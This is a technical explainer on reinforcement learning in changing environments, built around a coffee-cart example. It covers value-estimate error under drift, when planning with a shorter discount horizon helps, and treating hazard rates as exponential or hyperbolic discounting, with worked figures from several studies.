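Suppose an established cart on one pitch has daily takings that average 120 at first, with a standard deviation of 20, and the average falls by 0.12 a day. With γ = 0.9, the snapshot value starts at 1,200 and falls by 1.2 a day. The best step size is about 0.42, which keeps the typical error to at most 41, or 3.4 per cent of the value. With γ = 0.99, the value starts at 12,000 and falls by 12 a day. The formula now gives a step size above 4, but the largest allowed is 1. At that step size, the bound on the typical error is about 1,208, or 10 per cent of the value, and nearly all of it comes from lag.

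### Could a better learner avoid this cost?

Khodadadian also proves a lower bound for a model with one state and normally distributed noise. For any learning method, some sequence of values within the same limit on W produces an error that grows with the horizon, noise and drift in the same way as the upper bound, even if the learner sees all the observations before making any estimate. In this model, the value is 1/(1−γ) times the mean reward, so estimating a value from one reward multiplies the noise by the horizon. The learner can only reduce that noise by averaging rewards over time, and drift makes older rewards less useful.

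The two bounds agree on how the error grows but not on its size, because their constants are 2 and 1/4,096. They agree on the growth only when the values move slowly compared with the noise. At γ = 0.99, with one observation per step, the typical movement per step has to be below about 7 per cent of the noise's standard deviation. The cart's value moves by 60 per cent, so the bounds don't match in its case.

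The result for temporal-difference learning needs two strong assumptions. First, the learner must have a simulator of the current environment that can sample a transition from every state at every step, which the cart's program lacks. Second, all the transition probabilities must share an invariant distribution, meaning that one set of long-run shares of time in each state remains correct as the dynamics drift. For example, customers may come and go faster, but the share of days with a full set of regulars has to stay the same. A machine that becomes more likely to break down for good violates this assumption if the shared distribution gives the "working" state any weight, because the machine's long-run share of time in that state falls to zero.

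Choosing the best step size also requires knowing the noise and the drift. Khodadadian's method instead runs several learners with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and gives more weight to those whose past estimates were more accurate. To check the estimates, it simulates the current environment for a random number of steps and multiplies the final reward by 1/(1−γ), which gives the correct snapshot value on average. Each check takes an average of 1/(1−γ) simulator calls per state, so checking also takes more computation when the horizon is longer. The simulated environment doesn't drift during the check, so the method cannot detect the snapshot error.

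### When do wrong values lead to wrong actions?

The program with γ = 0.99 chose the wrong pitch because only the new one was declining. Suppose the whole street is losing customers, and takings at both pitches fall by 0.12 a day. The snapshot then overestimates both values by 1,188. The real values are 8,812 for staying and 9,719 for moving. Moving is still better by 907, because an error of any size doesn't affect the choice if it is the same for every action.

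The action gap of a state is the difference in value between its best and second-best actions. Zhang and colleagues show that if no action's value changes by more than ε, the gap shrinks by at most 2ε, which happens when the best action loses ε and the second-best gains ε. So the best action stays best wherever the gap is larger than 2ε. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) applies the same test to agents that use neural networks, where action scores can be wrong because the network is inaccurate or has changed since the last round of learning. The damage then depends on how often the agent visits states with small gaps.

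Long horizons make this test hard to pass, because errors grow with the horizon but action gaps often don't. With γ = 0.99, the snapshot value of moving today is 10,907. Staying today and then acting optimally, which in the snapshot means moving tomorrow, is worth 100 + 0.99 × 10,907, or about 10,898, so the gap is only 9. The test guarantees the right choice only if the error is below 4.5, which requires a drift rate below about 0.0005 a day. In fact, takings at the new pitch would have to fall by about 0.1 a day before staying became the better choice. The test is so conservative because it allows for errors that push the two values in opposite directions. Here the two actions lead to nearly the same future, so they share most of their error.

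A wrong action can also do little harm. If every action's estimated value is within ε of its true value, the action that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the real best. When only the new pitch declines, the program overestimates the value of moving by 1,188, but moving for good instead of staying leaves it only 281 worse off. Repeated mistakes can still add up to a total discounted loss of 2ε/(1−γ) if the agent loses 2ε at every step.

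*Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) reuses old action values in planning, based on the idea that good actions usually stay good after a small change in transition probabilities. It calls its bound on how much the values change "admittedly loose". The idea is least reliable when two actions are close in value and drift affects only one of them, as in Lecarpentier and Rachelson's test world. There, an agent with a γ of 0.9 can reach a goal by either of two bridges, and the right one is slightly shorter. Both are safe at first, but one or both become slippery with time. A planner that uses the snapshot always goes right, so it does well if the left bridge becomes slippery and badly if the right one does.

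When drift makes two actions equally good, small further changes can switch the best action back and forth. Zhang and colleagues designed a method that estimates how fast the environment is drifting, how much that speed is changing and how close the best actions are to a tie, then adjusts the settings of an existing learning algorithm. In tests with three algorithms on four simulated control tasks with noisy drift, the method improved the final result in all twelve combinations. On a spacecraft-landing task, it raised one standard algorithm's final score from 105 to 263.

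However, the method lowers the step size when drift is faster, while Khodadadian's formula raises it. The two results do not directly conflict, because Khodadadian's learner stores a separate value for each state, and large steps can make neural networks unstable. Zhang and colleagues also changed several settings at once and compared the method with algorithms whose settings stayed fixed, so the gains do not show that smaller steps helped. Their version for tree search looks further ahead when drift is faster. If the search uses a snapshot model, the model predicts those extra future steps least accurately.

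## When does planning with a shorter horizon give better decisions?

An agent whose model is wrong can make better decisions if it plans with a discount below the evaluation discount. When takings at the coffee cart's new pitch fall by 0.12 a day, a program that plans with 0.99 and a snapshot model moves the cart there. A program that plans with 0.9 leaves it at the old pitch, which is better even for an owner who evaluates with 0.99.

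The shorter horizon helped here only because the better choice also brought its reward sooner. A designer who routinely shortens the horizon needs a reason to expect it to help on average. The usual reason is statistical. A lower γ adds some bias but reduces noise, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes it as a common choice when data are limited. According to *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024), designers of systems for mobile health, medicine and education often plan with a reduced discount factor, or even with a γ of zero.

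### Why a longer horizon makes overfitting easier

Jiang and colleagues consider an agent that builds a model by counting how often each action led to each state, treats that model as exact and follows the policy that is best in it. With little data, a policy can look best because of accidents in the sample. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it becomes more likely as the number of candidate policies grows.

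The planning discount affects how many candidates there are. Fix the states, actions and rewards, and let the transition probabilities be anything at all. A policy is possibly optimal at a given γ if some set of transition probabilities makes it the best one. Jiang and colleagues prove three things about these policies:

- At γ = 0 there is only one, provided that no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward. The next state doesn't matter to such an agent, so errors in the transition model can't mislead it.
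- Raising γ never removes a policy from the set.
- With A actions and S states, the set contains at least A^(S−2) policies once γ is high enough, unless the highest reward is available in every state. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies that exist.

Any policy that is best in some environment at γ = 0.9 is also best in some environment at γ = 0.99. The second environment can be a slowed version of the first, in which the agent stays where it is with probability 10/11 at each step and otherwise moves as before. Every policy's value in the slow environment at γ = 0.99 is exactly ten times its value in the original at γ = 0.9, so the same policy is best in both.

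The theorem doesn't establish whether the set grows gradually with γ or jumps at some value. If it jumps, γ would be a poor tool for controlling its size. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drew random transition probabilities for problems with 10 states and 2 actions until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The number of different optimal policies they found rose gradually with γ, from 1 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. This is far below 256 because the theorem also counts policies that are optimal only in very unusual environments.

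### The bound on planning loss

The planning loss is the value the agent gives up by following its own policy instead of the best one, with both judged in the real environment by the evaluation discount. It is measured from the starting state where the gap is largest. Let H be the effective horizon of the planning discount and Hₑ that of the evaluation discount. If the agent has n samples of every state-action pair and no reward exceeds R, Jiang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the planning loss is at most

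R(Hₑ − H) + 2RH² √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n )

where Π is the number of possibly optimal policies at the planning discount.

The horizon term, R(Hₑ − H), is an upper bound on the reward the agent can miss by giving too little weight to the future. It falls to zero as the planning discount approaches the evaluation discount. The rest is the estimation term, which bounds the loss from errors in the model. It contains H twice because misjudging the next state can make the value estimate wrong by up to RH, and because such errors recur over about H steps. More data shrinks the estimation term but not the horizon term.

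Take 10 states, 2 actions, a maximum reward of 1, an evaluation discount of 0.99 and a 5 per cent chance that the bound fails. Using 2¹⁰ = 1,024 as an upper limit on Π at every γ gives:

| Planning discount | Horizon term | Bound with 10,000 samples per pair | Bound with 1,000,000 samples per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| 0.8 | 95 | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 100.9 | 82.1 |
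| 0.98 | 50 | 180.5 | 63.0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 521.8 | 52.2 |

With 10,000 samples, the bound is lowest near γ = 0.9, where it guarantees a loss of at most 95. That guarantee is almost useless, because no policy can lose more than 100 in this problem. With 1,000,000 samples, the bound reaches its lowest value, 52.1, at γ = 0.9896, so there is little reason left to shorten the horizon. Guaranteeing a loss below 10 would take about 27 million samples of each state-action pair.

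Arumugam and colleagues plotted the bound with their own estimate of Π and also found that an intermediate γ is best only for a narrow range of sample sizes. Above about 900,000 samples, their version of the bound was lowest at the full evaluation discount.

In this example, the bound is lowest at a horizon of about √n/10.4 steps, up to the evaluation horizon of 100, so four times as much data doubles the best horizon until it reaches that limit. This supports shortening the horizon when data are scarcer, but the formula is a poor guide to the actual length because its constants come from a worst case that few environments resemble.

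The formula also assumes that the agent knows the rewards. For estimated rewards, Jiang and colleagues give another bound that replaces the number of policies with a measure of how closely the policies' values can fit random noise. They show by simulation that this measure rises with γ, but don't prove it.

### How much shortening helped in experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. For each MDP, they generated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories of ten random actions. They then planned with discounts from 0 to 0.99 and evaluated every resulting policy with a discount of 0.99.

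The best planning discount was well below 0.99 at every size. Its average rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. The best discount also rose with data in almost every individual MDP, so the pattern isn't just an effect of averaging over different problems.

Fifty trajectories give an average of 25 samples per state-action pair. With so few samples, the bound is lowest at γ = 0 and guarantees nothing, so shortening the horizon worked much better in practice than the bound suggests. These environments also suit a short horizon. A single random step can take the agent to any of five of the ten states, so the effects of an action probably fade within a few steps and the agent loses little by ignoring the distant future. It would lose more in a problem with slower effects, such as running a cart that needs twenty days to build up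 its customers.

A shorter planning horizon can help even when the model is exact, because limited computation also causes planning errors. Jiang and colleagues tested a tree-search planner on RockSample, a benchmark task too large to solve exactly. The planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before acting. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward at all three settings, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

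Jiang and colleagues chose γ by cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, planned with two of them and evaluated the resulting policy in a model built from the third, rotating the parts. The losses were close to those of the best fixed γ at every sample size, although short-sighted policies can look too good in a model built from little data. When the environment drifts, a random split also can't reveal that the data are out of date, because the data used for evaluation are as old as the data used for planning. Holding out the most recent data would be a better check.

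### Does faster drift act like a smaller sample?

The theorem assumes a fixed environment, and extending it to a changing one is an inference that Jiang and colleagues do not make. Change limits how much data is still valid, because old samples describe transition probabilities that no longer hold. The agent then has to rely on recent samples, whereas in a fixed environment it can keep collecting them until its model is nearly exact.

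Suppose an agent makes one observation per step, spread evenly over 20 state-action pairs, and each observation stays usable for 200,000 steps. The agent then has 10,000 usable samples per pair, and the bound in the example above is lowest at a horizon of about ten steps. If the environment drifts ten times as fast and observations stay usable for only 20,000 steps, the agent has 1,000 usable samples per pair, and the bound is lowest at a horizon of about three steps.

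Averaging more samples reduces random sampling error, but a model made out of date by drift stays wrong however many old samples went into it. Part of the proof still applies to drift, because it holds for model errors of any cause. Suppose the agent knows exactly what the transition probabilities used to be, but up to 1 per cent of the probability in each state-action pair has since moved to other next states. The bound is then lowest at a horizon of about 25 steps, where it is 87 out of a possible 100. If less than a quarter of 1 per cent has moved, the bound gives no reason to shorten the horizon. Both calculations assume that the environment doesn't change again, so they leave out the snapshot error, which comes from changes after the agent has made its plan.

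Shortening the horizon can't protect an agent from wrong information about the present step either. At γ = 0 the agent ignores its transition model but still relies entirely on its reward estimates. If the program's estimate of what a pitch earns today is still 120 after the true figure has changed, no choice of γ corrects the error.

### Tetris and errors that more data would not remove

A lower γ can also help when the agent knows the rules exactly but can't represent the values exactly. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer studied a program that plays Tetris. The board has too many positions for a table of values, so the program approximates each value from features of the board.

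Every completed line counts the same whenever it comes, so the natural discount factor is 1. However, the program completed about 4,000 lines per game when trained with γ = 1 and just over 20,000 when trained with γ between 0.84 and 0.88. Both figures are undiscounted and averaged over ten training runs, with 100 test games per run.

Petrik and Scherrer divide the loss into a discount error, which has the same bound as the horizon term above, and an approximation error. The standard bound on the approximation error grows roughly with the cube of the horizon, so shortening the horizon lowers this bound quickly. For example, if the true discount is 0.9 and each step's approximation is off by 1 per cent of the largest possible value, the combined bound is lowest at a discount of about 0.8.

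However, they don't consider this a full explanation. The value lost by following a bad policy can't exceed the largest possible value, which grows only in proportion to the horizon. For long horizons, the standard bound therefore greatly overstates the real error, and lowering γ may reduce the approximation error no faster than it increases the discount error.

Their other explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse while approximation errors arise at every step. The board is ten squares wide and a piece has four squares, so the player completes a line about once every 2.5 pieces. Cutting off the distant future removes a lot of error and comparatively little reward. The calculation behind this is weak, though, because with a true discount of 0.99 it predicts a benefit only if the approximation error is at least 40 per cent of the largest value that a reward of 1 at every step could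 produce. The experiment is better evidence than either explanation.

Sparse rewards can also make a short horizon useless. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) states that lowering γ is not feasible when the task is long and rewards are sparse, such as when an agent has to reach a distant goal. The two views are compatible because a γ between 0.84 and 0.88 has an effective horizon of six to eight pieces, which is long enough to complete two or three lines. At that γ, an agent that gets its only reward after a thousand steps would have almost nothing to learn from.

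Long horizons cause a similar problem for neural networks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and update each value using their own estimate for the next step. Errors in the estimates pass from step to step and accumulate, and using larger networks did little or nothing to fix this. The paper compares this method with one that adds up the actual rewards from several steps before using an estimate, so that errors pass through fewer updates. Both methods used a γ of 1, so a designer can shorten the chain of estimates without giving future rewards less weight.

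### What else does the same job as a lower γ?

Statisticians call any technique that deliberately restricts a model to prevent overfitting regularisation. Amit and colleagues show exactly what kind of regularisation a lower γ provides in temporal-difference learning. For an evaluation discount γₑ, the size of each adjustment to V(s) can be rewritten as follows:

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) · [ (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s) ]

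The brackets contain the ordinary adjustment at the evaluation discount, with rewards scaled up, plus a final term that pulls V(s) towards zero. Adding a penalty on the square of the value estimate produces the same term. Planning with a discount of 0.9 is therefore the same as planning with 0.99 while multiplying rewards by 1.1, dividing the step size by 1.1 and adding a penalty of 0.05V(s)². The penalty discourages large value estimates, which are more likely to be errors when there is little data.

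In tests on 1,000 random four-by-four grids, a lower γ made value estimates more accurate when data were scarce. A standard penalty on the learner's parameters gave about the same improvement without lowering γ. In simulated robot tasks with at most 200,000 steps of experience, Amit and colleagues judged agents by their undiscounted reward. A γ of about 0.99 was best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps. Whether lowering γ or adding the penalty worked better varied from task to task.

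Arumugam and colleagues got nearly the same pattern without changing γ. Their agent planned as if a random action would replace its chosen one with probability ε, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to quirks of the model. An intermediate ε was best, and the best ε fell as data increased. The advantage of a short horizon in these experiments therefore comes from restricting the policies the agent can choose, and a designer can restrict them in other ways.

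Lowering γ is also a crude adjustment, because it applies equally to every state and action. Rathnam and colleagues prove that planning with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 leads to the same policy as keeping 0.99 and assuming that, with probability 1/11 at each step, the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the current state or action. These random jumps add the same amount to the value of every action. That amount doesn't affect which action is best, so the jumps only reduce how much the agent's choices influence what happens later.

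This is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation to the data for every ten real ones. A state-action pair with 100 real observations gets ten imaginary ones, and a pair with five gets half of one. A statistician would instead want a stronger correction where data are scarce. Rathnam and colleagues found that adding the same number of imaginary observations to every pair worked better than lowering γ, and they propose methods that set the strength of the correction separately for each pair. Amit and colleagues likewise found that lowering γ helped less when the data covered some states much more than others.

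This weakness is more serious when the environment drifts. Suppose the cart traded at the old pitch for a year, then moved and hasn't been back for six months. The program has plenty of data on the old pitch, but all of it is at least six months old. A lower γ would correct those estimates proportionally no more than the fresh ones from the new pitch. Correcting each estimate according to the age of its data would suit the problem better, though the experiments above used fixed environments and did not test this.

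Amit and colleagues also varied how quickly an environment mixes, meaning how soon the agent's starting point stops affecting where it is likely to be. Lowering γ improved value estimates more when mixing was slow, since a short record covers only part of such an environment. But slow mixing also means actions have lasting effects, which a short-sighted agent ignores. A lower γ can therefore help value estimates most in the same environment where it harms decisions most.

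### Hidden causes and wrong forecasts

An agent in a changing environment often can't observe what drives the change. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) examine whether such an agent gains less from a long horizon. They use the Blackwell discount factor, the value of γ above which the best policy no longer changes. Raising γ further can't improve decisions even with a perfect model, and with an imperfect model it only adds error.

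One experiment took 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer groups, so that the agent could see only which group it was in. As the number of groups fell, the Blackwell discount factor tended to fall too. With a single group, the agent can't tell any states apart, so it can't use its actions to reach better situations that it can recognise. A discount factor of γ = 0 is then as good as any other value, though the agent may still do badly.

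The explanation builds on *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, in which Jiang, Singh and Tewari study when a short horizon is harmless if the model is exact. The loss is small if all states have similar values, or if actions have little effect on which state comes next. Lefebvre and Durand prove that merging states can't increase the effect of actions. Merging also tends to even out values, because each group's value is an average over its states. The proof that values even out assumes that the agent's policy remains nearly optimal in the underlying environment, and in some of the simulations with a high γ the differences in value grew instead. The theory covers only finite sets of states, and Lefebvre and Durand describe their bound on the differences in value as quite loose.

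They also trained neural-network agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with different levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the longest horizon was best. With moderate noise, some shorter horizons did better than the longest, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

*Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) contains the experiment closest to drift. It separates the part of the environment that the agent can influence from outside inputs that it can't, such as patients arriving at a hospital during a pandemic. The agent knows how its actions work but has a wrong model of how the inputs change. The bound on the agent's loss again contains the horizon term. The other term multiplies γ/(1−γ) by the error in the input model and by a measure of how much the inputs matter, so it is zero at γ = 0.

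In Lefebvre and Durand's version of the pole-balancing task, the agent earns 0.5 per step in a safe zone in the middle and 1.25 in a high-reward zone on one side, and loses 0.25 per step anywhere else. The high-reward zone never moves in half of the cases, and switches sides with probability 0.9 at every step in the other half. The agents' model assumes that this zone always stays where it is, so when it does move, they plan with what amounts to a snapshot model. Lefebvre and Durand trained ten agents at each of five discount factors from 0.92 to 0.99 and tested each agent 100 times.

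Agents with longer horizons did better when the reward zone stayed put, because they accepted a temporary loss to reach it. When the zone kept switching, planning far ahead could lead to disastrous results, and the agents would have done better to stay in the safe zone. The best γ therefore depended on whether the snapshot was accurate about what the agent was planning for. Lefebvre and Durand suggest using a different γ for each input and prove that inputs with similar long-term effects have similar best values of γ. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex in γ, a stricter condition than the rough U shape found in experiments.

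They also point out that real agents have errors in their model of their own actions, and that the two kinds of error can compound. A reward zone that switches location on nine steps out of ten is an extreme case. If it stayed in place for several hundred steps at a time, an agent could reach it and collect the higher reward for most of that period, and the longer horizon could again be the better choice despite the wrong model.

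## Can the risk of change be treated as a discount rate?

The risk of change can be treated as a discount rate if the change ends the process, or if the rewards after the change don't depend on what the agent did before it. Otherwise, treating it this way can lead to the wrong choice. The argument for discounting is that a change can wipe out a reward before the agent collects it, so a later reward should be weighted by the chance that it will still exist. This argument doesn't depend on errors in the agent's model, and it applies even when the agent knows the risk exactly.

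### A constant risk of ending

Suppose an event that ends the process has a constant hazard rate λ. The chance of surviving t more steps is then e^(−λt). An agent that wants the largest total reward, and doesn't mind when it comes, should multiply a reward t steps away by this chance. That amounts to discounting with

γ = e^(−λ)

A discount factor γ of 0.99 corresponds to a hazard rate λ of about 0.01005, or a 1 per cent chance that the process ends at each step. The process then lasts 100 steps on average, which equals the effective horizon. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lender, who reasons in the same way when setting an interest rate to match the borrower's risk of default.

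*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that the discounted problem and the undiscounted problem with a random lifetime give every action the same value in every state, whatever policy the agent follows. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) points out that this equality holds only on average. If each step gives a reward of 1, the discounted return at γ = 0.99 is always 100. The undiscounted total over a random lifetime also averages 100, but its standard deviation is about 99.5, so an owner who wants to avoid very bad outcomes would not consider the two equivalent.

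The hazard doesn't have to be constant. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks of random length, such as a user's visit to a website. If the length doesn't depend on the agent's actions, the reward at step n should be weighted by the chance that the task lasts at least n steps. The bound on the reward lost while learning grows faster when very long tasks are more likely. With a constant hazard, it grows with the square root of the number of episodes. If the chance of lasting at least n steps is 1/n², it grows with the number of episodes to the power 2/3.

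The equivalence fails if the agent's actions affect when the process ends. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step when run hard, with a 1 per cent chance per step of breaking down permanently. Run gently, it earns 0.9 per step with a 0.5 per cent chance. The machine earns 180 on average before it breaks down if run gently, and 100 if run hard. An agent that replaces the risk with a γ of 0.99 for both actions would run it hard. The risk belongs in the transition probabilities, where it can differ between actions.

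Ribera Borrell and colleagues derive the correct learning formulas for tasks whose length depends on the policy, such as a robot reaching a target. The formulas include the expected running time, which changes as the policy improves. Leaving it out changes the effective step size during training. The correct formulas made learning faster in most of their experiments.

### What if the hazard rate is unknown?

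In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out how an agent should weigh future rewards when it knows that the hazard is constant but not how high it is. Suppose the agent's belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The chance of surviving t steps is then the average of e^(−λt) over this belief:

s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

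If the agent doesn't know the hazard, and its belief about it is an exponential distribution with mean k, it should discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+kt). With k = 0.05, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.17. If the agent knew that the hazard was exactly 0.05, the weight would be only 0.007. The weight is higher under uncertainty because a process that lasts 100 steps without an event probably had a low hazard all along. After t steps without an event, the expected hazard is k/(1+kt), which falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.025 after 20 steps and 0.008 after 100.

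Sozou's result requires a hazard that is unknown but fixed. If the environment instead drew a new λ from the same distribution at every step, the average chance of surviving each step would be 1/(1+k), and the weights would again be exponential, with a γ of 0.952 for k = 0.05. Hyperbolic discounting therefore suits an agent that faces a constant risk of unknown size, but not one whose risk is redrawn at every step.

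Hyperbolic weights can reverse a preference when both rewards move further away. Salvador (2024), in *Discounting Strategies for Planning in Hazardous Environments*, a master's thesis, gives an example with a reward of 1 and a reward of 10 that comes 25 steps later. With k = 1 the values are:

| Choice | Value of the smaller reward | Value of the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 after 1 step, or 10 after 26 steps | 0.50 | 0.37 |
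| 1 after 10 steps, or 10 after 35 steps | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The agent chooses the smaller reward in the first case and the larger one in the second. An agent with a fixed γ chooses the larger reward in both cases if γ is above 0.912, and the smaller one in both if γ is below that.

### Does the agent change its mind while it waits?

Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou compares two separate decisions, each made with the same initial uncertainty. This comparison doesn't show that an agent will abandon its plan as the rewards get closer. Suppose the agent in the example chooses 10 after 35 steps, and nine steps pass without an event. It now has a 10/11 chance of surviving one more step and a 10/36 chance of surviving 26 more. The smaller reward is therefore worth 0.91 and the larger one 2.8. Both values have risen tenfold, so the agent still prefers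 to wait.

Halevy (2005) proves more generally, in *Diminishing Impatience*, that a decision maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule is time-consistent, whatever the risk of ending, as long as any discounting for delay alone is exponential.

Dasgupta and Maskin go further and argue that waiting should make the agent more patient, because survival is evidence of a low hazard. This is true if the two rewards face separate risks with the same unknown rate. If neither reward has disappeared after nine steps, they are worth 0.95 and 4.2, so the larger one has become relatively more attractive. But if one event would remove both rewards, their relative value stays the same.

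The agent does change its mind if it reapplies the weights 1/(1+kt) at every step, measuring t from the present. It then acts as if it had learned nothing from surviving so far.

### Building a hyperbolic agent

The usual Bellman equation needs a fixed γ, so a learner can't simply replace γᵗ with 1/(1+kt). Fedus and colleagues get round this with the identity

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

A hyperbolic value is therefore a weighted average of exponential values with different discount factors. Their agent learns a value function for each of a finite set of discount factors and takes a weighted sum of them. One neural network produces all of the values, so the extra ones add little computation.

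They tested this in Pathworld, where the agent chooses once among several paths. Path i has i² steps and pays i at the end. The environment draws a hazard for each episode from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent can't observe it. The table shows the true values of five of the paths and the values that two agents with a fixed γ would assign them. The first agent treats the average hazard as the true one.

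| Path | Steps | Reward | True average | Value with γ = 0.951 | Value with γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2.07 | 1.91 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.22 | 1.43 | 2.66 |
| 6 | 36 | 6 | 2.14 | 0.99 | 2.41 |

An agent that uses the average hazard takes path 3, which is too short. With γ = 0.975, it takes path 4, one of the two best, but overestimates the reward it will get. Fedus and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.002 for the hyperbolic agent's values and at least 0.566 for agents with a single γ. When the hyperbolic agent's k was twice the true value, its error rose to 0.493. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, barely better than the 0.266 of an agent with γ = 0.975.

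Better value estimates did not always lead to better choices. Salvador ran a version of Pathworld with seven paths in which the agent could also switch to a longer path on the way. When the hyperbolic agent knew the average hazard, it only matched the best agent with a single γ, because both could pick the same path, but it did not require a search for that γ. When both agents had the wrong average hazard, the hyperbolic one did at least as well in the vast majority of cases.

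Fedus and colleagues also added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, a strong game-playing algorithm, and improved its results in 14 of 19 Atari games. However, an agent that learned the same value functions but acted on a single γ did about as well, so the improvement came from learning over several horizons at once rather than from acting on hyperbolic values.

### Keeping a hyperbolic agent consistent

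Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, object that this agent's policy doesn't depend on how long it has survived. In their method, an agent at time t weights a reward at a later time u by s(u)/s(t), the chance of surviving until u given that it has survived until t. The best action then depends on the time as well as the state. In a simulated investment task, the agent plans from the outset to spend its income early on, while the hazard might be high, and to start investing once it has survived for a while.

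Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, apply the same correction to the agent with many value functions. They multiply the weight on each discount factor γᵢ by γᵢᵗ and rescale the weights at every step. The weight gradually shifts to the higher discount factors, so the agent looks further ahead the longer it survives. The corrected agent did better than the uncorrected one in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent and a mean of 40 per cent over three runs per game. It still did better when the uncorrected agent received the time as an extra input. Both agents had the same hyperbolic objective, so the comparison supports consistency but doesn't show that hyperbolic discounting suits these games.

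Hyperbolic weights also cause a problem when there is no final step, because the weights 1/(1+kt) add up to infinity. A coffee cart with any steady income would then have an infinite value at either pitch. Mandal and colleagues exclude such weights because the weights imply an infinite average episode length. Schultheis and colleagues use a belief that puts less probability on hazards near zero, which makes the weights fall faster. Moghimi and colleagues switch to a fixed γ after a chosen date.

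### Can an agent learn the hazard from experience?

Salvador also built an agent that estimates the hazard, the chance that an episode ends at each step, and sets γ to 1 minus that estimate. The agent calculates the estimate as α/(α+β), adding 1 to α and T to β after an episode of T steps. It then updates γ and, from ten policies it computed in advance for discount factors between 0.5 and 0.989, picks the one whose discount factor is closest to γ.

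The test environment was a ten-by-ten grid with rewards in about 30 per cent of its cells. A random move replaced the chosen one 10 per cent of the time. With a fixed hazard of 0.05, the estimate settled near the true value after roughly 20 episodes. In tests with hazards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the agent soon earned about as much as one that knew the hazard.

In a second test, the hazard rose and fell between 0.01 and 0.19 in a cycle of 50 episodes. The original estimate adapts too slowly for this, because each new episode counts for less as the data pile up. Salvador therefore had the agent regularly divide α and β by a constant. This leaves the estimate unchanged but makes it respond faster to new episodes. Over 200 episodes, the mean squared error was:

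| Divisor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 (no reduction) | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 0.0029 |
| 10 | 0.0024 |
| 20 | 0.0034 |
| 40 | 0.0056 |

An agent that always guessed the average hazard of 0.1 would have had an error of about 0.0041. Without the reduction, the estimate was worse than this constant guess, and even with the best divisor, the typical error was about 0.05. But Salvador found that the agent earned nearly as much as one that knew the current hazard, which suggests that rewards in this grid don't depend much on the exact γ.

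These tests favour the method in several ways. The agent knew everything about the environment except the hazard, which stayed constant within each episode. Every event ended the episode and removed all later rewards, so the hazard was equivalent to a discount. The agent could also learn from hundreds of endings, whereas the cart's program has only one stretch of experience and, before the first change, can observe only that no change has happened yet.

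### When there is life after the change

A regime change usually leaves the agent in a new environment where it can still earn rewards. Let h be the chance that the regime changes before the next step. Let V(s) be the best value before the change, and W(s) the best value from state s just after it. If the agent notices the change and can't affect its timing, the Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of the expected value of [ r + γ(1−h)V(s′) + γhW(s′) ]

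If the change ends everything, W is zero and the agent should plan exactly as if its discount factor were γ(1−h). With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.02, that is 0.9702, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 34. The same discount factor is right if W is positive but equal in all states, because the last term then adds the same amount, γhW/(1−γ(1−h)), to the value of every policy and doesn't affect which one is best. More generally, the equivalence holds whenever the agent's earlier actions can't influence W. In all these cases, planning with 0.9702 gives the best policy for an owner who still evaluates with 0.99.

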